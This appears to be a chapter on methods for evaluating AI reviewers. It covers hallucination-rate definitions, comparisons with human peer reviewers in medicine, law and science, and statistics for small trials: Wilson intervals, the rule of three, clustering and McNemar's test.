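The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted hallucination rate with an unusual denominator. Its benchmark, which it introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), asks factual questions and allows models to decline them. The rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

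hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79% at its maximum setting. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is about 57% because that rate is calculated only over the 21% of questions it didn't get right. Reading the rate as the percentage of all answers that are made up would overstate that percentage by a factor of nearly five.

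The hallucination rate can also rise when a model answers more questions correctly. In September, on the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, but its wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24% of all questions.

The lowest rates on the current version are 4% for two Gemini 4 models and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate should be read alongside accuracy. It is useful for finding out whether a model declines questions it can't answer. An engineering firm can't use it to estimate how often a model will misreport a file it is given, because the questions test the model's recall.

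Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule, closer to a firm's needs, in a benchmark of 120 legal tasks it runs with the legal software company Harvey. It checks each finished document against its sources and gives no credit if it finds even one material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement.

### Dating the evidence

A statement can be true when the model makes it but false on the date of the case. Testers who overlook this may conclude that the model invented something real, as seems to have happened in a November study of agent instruction files. These text files tell coding agents how to behave in a software project, for example which commands to run.

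Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to such files and tested whether three AI review tools would raise them too. Two people compared each AI review with the human concerns.

| Tool | Model | Concerns raised (of 1,912) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 3.2% |
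| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 | 1.3% |

Thirty-eight of the concerns were about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project. The tools flagged none of them, although a simple search would show that a directory doesn't exist. This is a good reason to carry out the five steps explicitly instead of relying on a general request for a review to cover them.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. Each tool ran once, with its standard code-review command, and many of the changes also included ordinary code that could have diverted the reviews. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were single-sentence dismissals. Yang and colleagues attribute its last place to a lack of effort, which makes it hard to accept their view that the low rates show a ceiling for the task. They also gave no credit for valid concerns that the humans had not raised.

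They then describe three ways in which the tools were actively wrong, with one example of each:

- **False affirmation.** A file referred to a directory that didn't exist, and OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure.
- **Contradiction.** A developer had decided to concentrate on Python 3.12 and ignore graphics processors for the time being. Codex recommended the opposite on both points.
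- **Fabrication.** A human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the current version with long-term support. Codex and Claude Code both called Java 25 the latest such version and told the developer to update the file.

The false affirmation is a false statement about the case file. The contradiction is a disagreement about what the project should do, so it would count as a mistaken judgement, if it was a mistake at all. Yang and colleagues give no rate for any of the three errors.

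The Java example is not a fabrication. Oracle's (2026) support roadmap lists Java 25 as a long-term support release from September 2025. Java 21 came out in September 2023. The file belonged to a Microsoft project, and Microsoft (2025) described Java 25 as the newest long-term support release in December 2025. The study drew its cases from an April 2026 snapshot, so the tools must have run after that, when their statement was true.

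The paper doesn't give the date of the human review, so we can't tell whether the human was right. Java 21 was the latest long-term support version until September 2025. If the review took place before then, the human was right and the tools applied a later fact to an old case; otherwise, the tools were right. Both models may have learned about Java 25 in training, which is a simpler explanation than Yang and colleagues' claim that the two tools were "converging on the same invented version".

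The engineering firm could easily make the same mistake in a trial on old assessments. If the model criticises a 2022 assessment for ignoring a rule that a standards body added in 2024, an adjudicator checking the 2022 edition would not find the rule and might label it a fabrication. The rule exists, though, so the finding is wrong for that assessment but would be correct for a new one.

For each claim alleged to be fabricated, adjudicators should record the source supporting the allegation, the source's date and the date of the case. A statement that is true at one date and false at the other needs its own label, such as "wrong date". The firm should also put the date of each case in the prompt to show which edition of a standard the model should apply.

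## Comparing the model with human reviewers

The invented model found 65% of the logged issues. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how many of them an engineer would find in the same assessments. The reviewers who wrote the log can't serve as the comparison, because they always score 100% against their own list.

### Scoring people by the same rule

The firm needs to compare the model with a reviewer who did not write the log of issues. Suppose another engineer reviews the same 25 assessments without seeing the log or the model's output, and the testers match her findings to the 60 logged issues as strictly as they matched the model's. If she finds 36 of them (60%), the model's 65% looks respectable by comparison.

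The comparison is fair only if the human reviewer had the same files, instructions and engineering standards as the model. If only the model received a checklist of common faults, the comparison would also measure the effect of the checklist. The adjudicators should also check the reviewer's findings that don't match an issue in the log. Otherwise, only the model would get credit for finding real issues that are missing from the log.

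If the archive holds two independent reviews of each case, the firm doesn't need a new reviewer. Testers can treat one review as the answer key, score both the model and the other reviewer against it, and then repeat the test with the two reviewers swapped. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, which would look like a failure if readers didn't know that another human covered 25.8%.

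### Choosing the people

Reviewers vary a lot, so the firm also has to choose which ones to compare with the model, based on the work the model would do.

| Yardstick | When it is the right one |
|---|---|
| A typical reviewer | The model would take cases that now go to whoever is free. |
| The best reviewer | The model would take cases that now go to the most trusted expert. |
| A panel | The model would replace several people who combine their findings. |
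| A reviewer using the model | People would still decide, but with the model's output in front of them. |

A panel of reviewers is usually harder to outperform than one person because its members notice different things. A claim that a model is "better than human reviewers" could refer to a panel or an individual, and a model that outperforms a tired volunteer may still be much worse than a firm's best engineer.

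### Typical lawyers

*VLAIR*, an October 2025 study by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared four AI products with practising lawyers on 200 questions of American legal research. An American law firm supplied the lawyers, who received the same questions and instructions as the products and could use any resource except generative AI. At least two other lawyers or law librarians then scored each anonymised answer. Accuracy made up half of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and readiness to send to a client or colleague 10%. The products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

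The same scoring rule applied to both sides, but it put the lawyers at a disadvantage. Evaluators worked from reference answers, and the lawyers tended to write shorter answers that left out some of the expected elements. The lawyers also had fewer zero scores than the products, which suggests that their answers were often right but incomplete. A client who wanted a brief and correct answer might have ranked the two sides differently.

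Some of the study's other numbers are hard to reconcile. Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and lost by an average of 9 points where the lawyers did better. Those margins would put the products about 21 points ahead overall, but their actual lead was 5 to 9 points. These figures can't all be simple averages over the same questions, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

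The study scored only products whose vendors agreed to take part (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and OpenAI), and any vendor could withdraw before publication. Vendors that had signed up for legal research in Vals AI's previous study chose not to join this one. The missing products may therefore be worse than those scored. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer. It collected the answers in July 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what such products can do in late 2026.

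### Typical peer reviewers

#### The *BMJ* experiment

The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, tested its own reviewers with planted errors. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, disguised their origins, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. They sent the papers to the reviewers several months apart. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a training package to study at home, and a third got no training. Two researchers who did not know the reviewers' groups counted the major errors that each review identified, and their counts agreed closely.

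*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0, so the hit rate was about 30% throughout. On the second paper, the trained groups found roughly one more error than the untrained group, but the training had no clear benefit after six months.

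The reviewers' verdicts were much better than their lists of errors. The papers were poor enough to reject, and 76% to 92% of reviewers, depending on the group, recommended rejecting the second one. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had enough reasons to reject, in which case 30% understates the share of errors they could have found. But this can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did.

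The conditions may also have affected the result. The reviewers worked unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study, which could have made them more or less careful. Only 48% of the reviewers the journal considered took part.

#### Fifteen models on the same papers

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint on medRxiv in which they gave the *BMJ* manuscripts to 15 language models. They also put the same 14 types of error into randomised trials from 2026, to reduce the risk that the models had memorised the originals. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article on the Russian science site N+1, reports that the models caught between 53% and 99% of the errors, while people caught about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 caught the most, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 94%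 and GPT-6 Luna caught 86%.

Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, an article on a Polish technology site, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96%, and up to 99% on the newer papers. The *BMJ* reviewers never saw the newer papers, so the 99% should not be compared with their 27%, and 96% is the fairer figure. The 27% probably covers all 14 errors. The reviewers found about 30% of the major errors and only about one of the five minor ones, as Houghton (2022) notes in *Keep calm and carry on*.

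Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing which model had written each one. The top-scoring model is also Anthropic's. In Mahmud's study of circuit designs, judge models favoured their own developer's models by up to 9 percentage points even when the names were hidden. A bias of that size could easily reverse the order of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but it is far too small to explain the gap between the models and the human reviewers.

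The human reviewers and the models also seem to have had different judges. The 27% appears to come from the original counts, which would mean that researchers scored the people and models scored the models. Having the model judges score a sample of the old human reviews would show whether they are more generous than the researchers.

Memory is probably not the main explanation for the models' success. The *BMJ* put the test papers and a description of the errors on its website, so models could have seen both in training, but Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well on the trials from 2026. A more serious limitation is that the errors were planted and include textbook flaws such as biased randomisation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that current models can check a trial report for well-known flaws more thoroughly than a typical reviewer does, but weaker evidence about unusual flaws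 that no checklist contains.

Гоменюк gives no false-alarm rate, so some of the models may have high hit rates because they criticise almost everything. In *SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark of errors in scientific work, GPT-5.4 caught 62% of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10% under a rule that disqualified any run with a false positive. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45% under that rule. Few human reviewers would do well under it either, but an editor choosing between these two models would want to see their scores with and without it.

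### The best reviewer of each paper

In their study of 82 *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues set a harder standard by comparing AI reviewers with the best human reviewer of each paper as well as the worst. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours on the 2,960 criticisms, and picked the best and worst human reviews after reading all of them. A review picked as the best in hindsight is harder to beat than one by the reviewer an editor would have trusted most beforehand, because even good reviewers sometimes write weak reviews.

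The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could open each paper's supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publisher's site. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper.

The last column below shows the composite measure, which counted a criticism only if it was correct, well supported and given the highest of three grades for significance. All results are averages over papers.

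| Reviewer | Correct | Significance, if correct (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence, if at least marginally significant | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

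All three models were correct less often than the best human reviewer, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Only GPT-5.2's lead on the composite score was statistically significant.

#### How far the experts agreed

Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on 85.8% of the correctness ratings, 88.0% of the evidence ratings and only 59.9% of the significance ratings. The composite depends heavily on significance, so other scientists might have produced rather different percentages.

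Agreement on correctness was also weaker than the AC1 of 0.82 might suggest. Kappa was only 0.28, because most criticisms were correct. If both raters used "incorrect" equally often, these figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only about a third of the time. Random disagreement like this would tend to shrink a real gap between people and models, not create one, but it means experts could differ on many of the AI reviewers' "incorrect" criticisms.

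The scientists' comments help to explain the disagreement. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that an AI reviewer had criticised something normal in the field. For instance, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that the research collaboration at CERN keeps internal. The details were missing, but a specialist would not have expected them. Another 37 comments complained that an AI reviewer had wrongly said something was missing from the paper.

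#### What the five-point cap changes

Human reviewers made 8.8 criticisms per review on average, and AI reviewers, who were limited to five, made 4.2. Kim and colleagues describe this cap as a stricter bar for AI. They are right about coverage, since a reviewer limited to five points can't cover a list of nine. But the cap could just as well help AI reviewers on the composite, because it gives them a reason to leave out typos. The test would have been fairer if human reviewers had also been asked for their five best points.

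The best human reviewers compare better with GPT-5.2 on the number of useful criticisms than on the percentage. The scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 by GPT-5.2, counting a criticism twice if two scientists gave it full marks. An author would have received about twice as many first-rate criticisms from the best human reviewer, but also more weak ones. This may be why the scientists judged GPT-5.2's whole review to be at least as good as the best human's in only 48.6% of comparisons, even though GPT-5.2 had a higher composite score.

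A later test suggests that the cap did little to raise the AI reviewers' quality. On the benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the ratings, raising GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to 15 increased its coverage of good human criticisms from 26.6% to 42.3%, while its precision hardly changed (93.8% to 95.5%). But models rated the criticisms in this test, and scientists might have been less impressed by the extra ones.

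#### Newer models

The three models date from late 2025, so the study can't show how the best models of December 2026 compare with people. A newer model isn't necessarily a better reviewer. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 had a lower F1 than GPT-5.2 (41.4% against 47.4%), and Claude Opus 4.7 was level with Claude Opus 4.5.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found a much larger advantage for AI with a somewhat newer model. They used 124 papers that scholars had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts for careful reviews before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, in one condition with only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions, and in the other with a special prompt and web access. The AI reviews did better on every measure and made incorrect claims at about a third of the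 human rate.

King and Worthington took several sensible precautions. They used GPT-5.5, from a different developer, as their main judge, and also had former journal editors compare a sample of the reviews. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge simply preferred AI prose.

King and Worthington's result on correctness is the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found. The newer model and the different papers and reviewers may explain some of the difference. The two teams may also have defined "incorrect" differently. King and Worthington checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. GPT-5.2's complaint about the physics paper would pass that check, since the details were missing, but the specialist who called it irrelevant was applying knowledge that is not in the manuscript. An engineering firm would want claims checked against both the document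 and specialist knowledge.

### Showing that a model is no worse than a person

If the model is much cheaper than a firm's engineers, it may only need to perform no worse than they do. But testers often claim that a model is no worse merely because they found no difference, and a small trial can easily miss one.

*Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Olsson, 2026) describes a trial in which two medical students assessed 12 published studies with and without GPT-4o, an old model by then. GPT-4o also assessed the studies on its own. No two of these conditions differed significantly on any measure after correction for multiple comparisons. With two students and 12 studies, however, the trial could easily have missed a difference large enough to matter. Olsson calls for larger studies and doesn't claim the result proves that the model is as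 good as a student.

To show that a model is no worse, testers have to rule out a meaningful loss. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test:

1. Choose the measure that matters, such as the hit rate on dangerous faults.
2. Decide on the largest loss that would be acceptable, called the margin.
3. Run the trial and calculate a confidence interval for the model's score minus the person's score.
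4. Claim that the model is no worse only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

Kim and colleagues' results show how this differs from looking for a significant difference. Suppose a journal had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points on the composite.

| Model | Lead over the best human | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
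| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 points | 3.0 to 20.3 | Better |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 points | −3.2 to 13.0 | No worse |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.0 points | −6.7 to 10.6 | Not shown |

Neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor Gemini 3.0 Pro differed significantly from the best human. The data rule out Claude Opus 4.5 being more than 5 points worse, but Gemini 3.0 Pro could be nearly 7 points worse, so the journal could not call it "no worse" despite its slightly higher average.

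The margin should depend on the consequences of a lower hit rate. If a firm's assessments contain 200 dangerous faults a year, a 5-point drop would mean 10 more missed faults, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Testers should also choose the measure in advance, because the choice can affect the result. On correctness alone, all three models did significantly worse than the best human.

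The invented trial is too small to support a claim of this kind. Suppose the model and the new engineer found the same 26 of the 60 logged issues, the model alone found another 13, and the engineer alone found another 10. The model's hit rate is 5 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +21 points, so the firm could not rule out a true hit rate 10 points below the engineer's.

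### When two reviewers make different mistakes

The same numbers look much better if the firm plans to use the model alongside the engineer. Together they found 49 of the 60 issues, or 82%, though neither found more than 65% alone. What the model adds is the share of issues that it finds and she misses:

combined hit rate = engineer's hit rate + share of issues found only by the model

Suppose a second model finds 45 of the 60 issues (75%), including 35 of the 36 that the engineer found. Its hit rate is 10 percentage points higher than the first model's, but it and the engineer together find only 46 issues (77%), three fewer than the engineer and the first model. A firm that chose the model with the higher hit rate to work alongside its engineer would therefore miss more issues.

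The study by Kim and colleagues suggests that AI reviewers can find valid problems that human reviewers miss. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists rated 81.8% of these AI-only criticisms correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI criticisms that did have a counterpart, but less often gave the AI-only ones the highest grade for significance. Of the AI-only criticisms, 48.1% met all three standards, almost exactly the same rate as for all criticisms by the best human reviewers.

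In their comments, scientists often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistical methods (45 comments) and for reading the submitted code (28 comments). One admitted that they don't usually look at code because it takes so long. A journal might therefore rely on a model for these checks and on a specialist for judging what is normal in the field.

Three AI reviewers together covered 46.3% of the human criticisms, compared with 26.9% for one. Adding models helped less than it would have if each had found the criticisms independently, in which case three would have covered about 61%. The three commented on the same part of the paper for 83.0% of the human criticisms. Authors who received three AI reviews instead of three human ones would therefore hear about most of the same passages but fewer than half of the same problems.

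Kim and colleagues also compared every possible pair of criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper. The criticisms matched in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. The five-point cap exaggerates this contrast. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share one, 1 of the 16 pairs matches (6%). If they make eight each and share two, they still share a quarter of their criticisms, but only 2 of the 64 pairs match (3%). Human reviews were about twice as long as AI reviews, so list length might explain a factor of about two, but the AI reviewers would still overlap considerably more than the human reviewers did.

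A combined hit rate of 82% is also possible only if the engineer reads all of the model's findings, accepts the real ones and rejects the 31 false alarms. The physicians in the NOHARM study often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested, so the firm should measure the hit rate of engineers who use the model's output. It could have each engineer review some assessments with the model and others without it, assigned at random.

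The firm should include pairs of engineers in that test. Almost any second reviewer will catch something the first one missed, so an engineer with a model should do better than an engineer alone. If the firm is choosing between buying the model and keeping the second reviewer, a fair test would compare an engineer using the model with two engineers who work independently and pool what they find.

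## Why a small trial gives weak evidence

The invented model agreed with the reviewers on 20 of 25 assessments. With another 25 from the same archive it might have agreed on 17 or 23, because some sets happen to suit it better than others. The 80% is only an estimate of the rate the firm would see over thousands of assessments. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that long-run rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated trials.

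| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 20/25 = 80% | 61% to 91% |
| Specificity | 12/15 = 80% | 55% to 93% |
| Hit rate | 8/10 = 80% | 49% to 94% |
| Precision of the flags | 8/11 = 73% | 43% to 90% |

The firm's trial can't rule out a hit rate as low as 49% or as high as 94%. A model would miss about half of the faulty assessments at the lower rate and about one in 17 at the higher rate, and the firm would treat those two models very differently.

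These intervals come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the hit rate, *p* is 0.8 and *n* is 10, so *z*²/*n* is 0.384:

centre = (0.8 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.717

margin = 1.96 × √(0.016 + 0.0096) / 1.384 = 0.227

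The interval runs from 0.717 − 0.227 to 0.717 + 0.227, or 49% to 94%. Its centre is 72% rather than 80% because the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%, though less strongly as the number of cases grows.

### Why the usual formula fails

Most published error bars for language models use a simpler formula:

interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard formula for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Ten results are too few to rely on this approximation. For the hit rate, the formula gives 55% to 105%, although a rate can't exceed 100%. If the model had caught all ten faulty assessments, the square root in the formula would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, which would leave no uncertainty after only ten cases. Wilson's formula gives 72% to 100%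 for the same result.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often the usual 95% confidence intervals miss the true accuracy rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

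Much of this shortfall comes from tests with a perfect score or a score of zero, for which the usual method produces an interval with no width. When the true rates are spread evenly, every possible score is equally likely. On a ten-question test, these are 2 of the 11 possible scores, so the interval can contain the true rate at most about 82% of the time. On a 100-question test, they are 2 of the 101 possible scores, which accounts for most of the 2.5-point shortfall.

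The problem is milder when a reviewer's true rate is not extreme, but it remains. If the invented model's true hit rate were 80% and the firm repeated its trial of ten faulty assessments many times, the usual interval would contain 80% in about 89% of trials, and Wilson's in about 97%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The simplest Bayesian method starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 8 hits out of 10 it gives 48% to 94%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Given the starting assumption, the firm could then say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. Bayesian methods also extend more easily to measures that are not simple averages, such as F1. For a plain percentage the choice hardly matters, and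 both methods take only a line or two of code.

### Too few faulty cases

The hit rate depends only on the faulty cases, so adding sound ones does not narrow its interval. A large trial can therefore still give an imprecise hit rate if few of its cases are faulty. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on medical triage, using 400 cases that three physicians had labelled as hazardous or benign. Half of the cases were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 12 of those 200 messages contained a hazard, so each hazard caught or missed changed the hit rate on these messages by about 8 percentage points.

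A physician wrote the other 200 cases, of which 132 contained hazards. One of the models, Steerling-8B, caught 47 of the 132 hazards in the written cases and 4 of the 12 in the real ones, or 51 of 144 overall.

| Cases | Hazards caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 47 of 132 | 36% | 28% to 44% |
| Real | 4 of 12 | 33% | 14% to 61% |
| All | 51 of 144 | 35% | 28% to 44% |

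Basu and colleagues report the last row, which mostly describes performance on the written cases because they contain 92% of the hazards. A hospital would care more about the real messages, but the trial gives very little evidence about the model's hit rate on them. If the model had caught two more of the hazards in them, that rate would have been 50%. The real messages give much better evidence about specificity, because 188 of them are benign.

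### When the trial finds no fabrications

Suppose a second model reviews the 25 assessments and the adjudicators find no fabrications. Before concluding that the model doesn't fabricate, the firm should ask how high the true fabrication rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of a clean result.

If a share *f* of the model's reviews contain a fabrication, the chance that *n* reviews in a row are clean is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit:

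*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

| Clean reviews | Highest plausible fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A firm that sends out 1,000 reviews a year could find no fabrications in a trial of 25 and still send out about 110 reviews that contain one. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would need about 300 reviews with no fabrications.

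A Wilson interval gives a slightly higher upper limit than the rule of three. Basu and colleagues adjusted features inside their other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to try to correct its 79 missed hazards. This corrected none of them, and the paper gives the success rate a 95% interval of 0% to 4.6%. The rule of three gives 3.8%, because it allows a 5% chance of error at the upper end, while a two-sided interval allows about 2.5% at each end.

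The rule also assumes that the adjudicators catch every fabrication. If they caught only half, the limit for 25 clean reviews would be about 23%.

Counting statements instead of reviews makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because 16 statements from one review provide less evidence than 16 from different reviews. If the 25 reviews contained 400 statements of fact and none was fabricated, the rule would give a limit of 0.75% instead of 11%, but only by treating all 400 statements as separate pieces of evidence.

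### Several issues in one document

A model's results on issues in the same document tend to be similar. If the model misreads a drawing, it may miss all three faults the drawing shows, whereas a clearly written assessment may help it find every issue. Statisticians call such groups of issues clusters and measure the similarity within them by the intraclass correlation. This is 0 if knowing that the model found one issue doesn't help predict whether it found the others in that document, and 1 if it always finds all of them or none.

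The design effect is the factor by which clustering reduces the effective number of issues:

design effect = 1 + (average issues per document − 1) × correlation

The invented trial has 60 logged issues in 25 assessments, an average of 2.4 per assessment. If the correlation between issues in the same assessment is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 1.4 × 0.3 = 1.42, so the 60 issues give about as much information as 42 independent ones.

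| Correlation within an assessment | Effective number of issues | 95% interval for the 65% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52% to 76% |
| 0.3 | 42 | 50% to 78% |
| 1 | 25 | 45% to 81% |

Correlation within documents weakens the evidence more when each document contributes more items. The model reported four findings per assessment, so at the same correlation the design effect for its precision is 1.9, and the interval around its 69% precision widens from 59–77% to 56–80%. With 16 statements per review, the design effect is 5.5. The 400 clean statements would then provide as much evidence as about 73 independent ones, and the upper limit on the fabrication rate would be about 4% of statements, not 0.75%.

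The firm can estimate the true correlation only roughly from 25 documents, so the 0.3 is an assumption, and it would be sensible to report the interval for a higher value too. A common alternative is to calculate a clustered standard error, which widens the usual interval when results from the same document resemble each other. Bowyer and colleagues tested this on simulated data and found that, with few questions, the 95% intervals still contained the true value less than 95% of the time. They prefer a Bayesian model in which every document has its own difficulty.

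### Comparing two reviewers on the same cases

If the model and an engineer review the same assessments, the firm can compare their verdicts case by case. Suppose an engineer who did not write the original verdicts judges the 25 assessments, and the firm counts a verdict as right if it matches the record.

| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 14 | 6 | 20 |
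| Model wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 25 |

The model was right on 80% of the 25 assessments and the engineer on 64%. They did equally well on 17, so the model's lead depends on only the other eight. The model did better on six of these and the engineer on two.

McNemar's test asks how often a split this uneven would arise by luck between two equally good reviewers. In that case each of the eight would be like a coin toss. Eight tosses can come out in 256 ways, of which 28 give six heads, 8 give seven and 1 gives eight. Doubling the total allows for an equally uneven split in the engineer's favour:

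*p*-value = 2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 0.29

Luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 about 29% of the time, so the 16-point lead is weak evidence that the model is better. Even a 7 to 1 split would give a *p*-value of 0.07, above the customary threshold of 0.05. A 15 to 5 split would give 0.04, but at the current rate of disagreement the firm would need about 63 assessments to get 20 disagreements.

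The same test can compare two versions of a model. In another attempt to repair Qwen 2.5 7B, Basu and colleagues added a correction to the model's internal activity while it wrote. At the highest strength, this turned 19 of its 79 misses into hits and 4 of its 65 hits into misses. The *p*-value for a split of 19 to 4 is about 0.003, so the improvement was probably real. But the altered model still missed 64 of the 144 hazards, and a hospital should not accept that many misses just because the improvement was statistically significant.

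### The TASTE benchmark

TASTE tests whether models can pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers preferred from each of 92 pairs. That is more cases than many firms could collect, but the results are still hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%, so it may be doing little better than chance.

It was also the best of 19 models. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. Baig and colleagues report scores from 41% to 60%, with an average of 52%, so the models as a group did about as well as they would have by guessing.

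Claude Fable 5 may still have some skill, because its score rose with reasoning effort in both formats. It went from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it graded proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both. However, both tests used the same 92 pairs, which are too few to detect modest skill reliably. A model that truly agreed with the researchers 60% of the time would have only about an even chance of scoring high enough to rule out guessing, compared with about 80% if there were 200 pairs.

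The pairs are not independent, which makes it harder to compare the models with people. The 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one of these can lose many points. If all the pairs were independent, Claude Fable 5's 17-point gap from the estimated human accuracy of 77% would have an interval of roughly 4 to 31 points. If the repetition halved the effective number of pairs, the interval would be about −2 to 36. The average model is 25 points behind, and the interval for that gap would stay above zero even with half as many effective pairs.

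The human figure is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues calculated it on 85 pairs, because the other researchers' scores were tied on the remaining seven. They had dropped some pairs to stop a few proposals from dominating the benchmark, and dropping different ones would have put human accuracy anywhere from 70% to 82%. One researcher's preferences supplied the answers for about 40% of the pairs. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' LessWrong forum post also worried that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little for a considered opinion.

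The safest conclusion is that most of the 19 models are clearly worse than experienced researchers at predicting what other researchers prefer. Claude Fable 5 is probably worse too. Its score and Kimi K3's 59% are not enough to choose between the two models.

### What the intervals leave out

A confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from which cases happened to be sampled. Other errors can be larger, and adding cases won't necessarily reduce them.

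One such error comes from trying many prompts and reporting only the best score, which tends to be too high. Suppose the firm tries ten prompts on its ten faulty assessments, and each has a true hit rate of 80%. If the results were independent, there would be a 68% chance that at least one prompt caught all ten. The chance is lower in practice because the prompts are tested on the same cases, but the bias remains. The interval of 72% to 100% for a score of ten out of ten doesn't account for the other nine attempts. The firm should test the best prompt on new cases.

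The prompt can change a model's score a lot, even when nobody chose it to favour a particular result. On TASTE, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when prompted to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when prompted to give its own judgement. With the second prompt, it would have outscored Claude Fable 5, which scored 60% with either prompt.

The interval is also valid only if the cases represent the work the model will do. If all 25 assessments came from one site with unusually tidy paperwork, expanding the trial to 2,500 assessments from that site would give a precise estimate of the rate there, not of the rate across the model's intended work. A larger sample would also repeat any errors in the reference standard.

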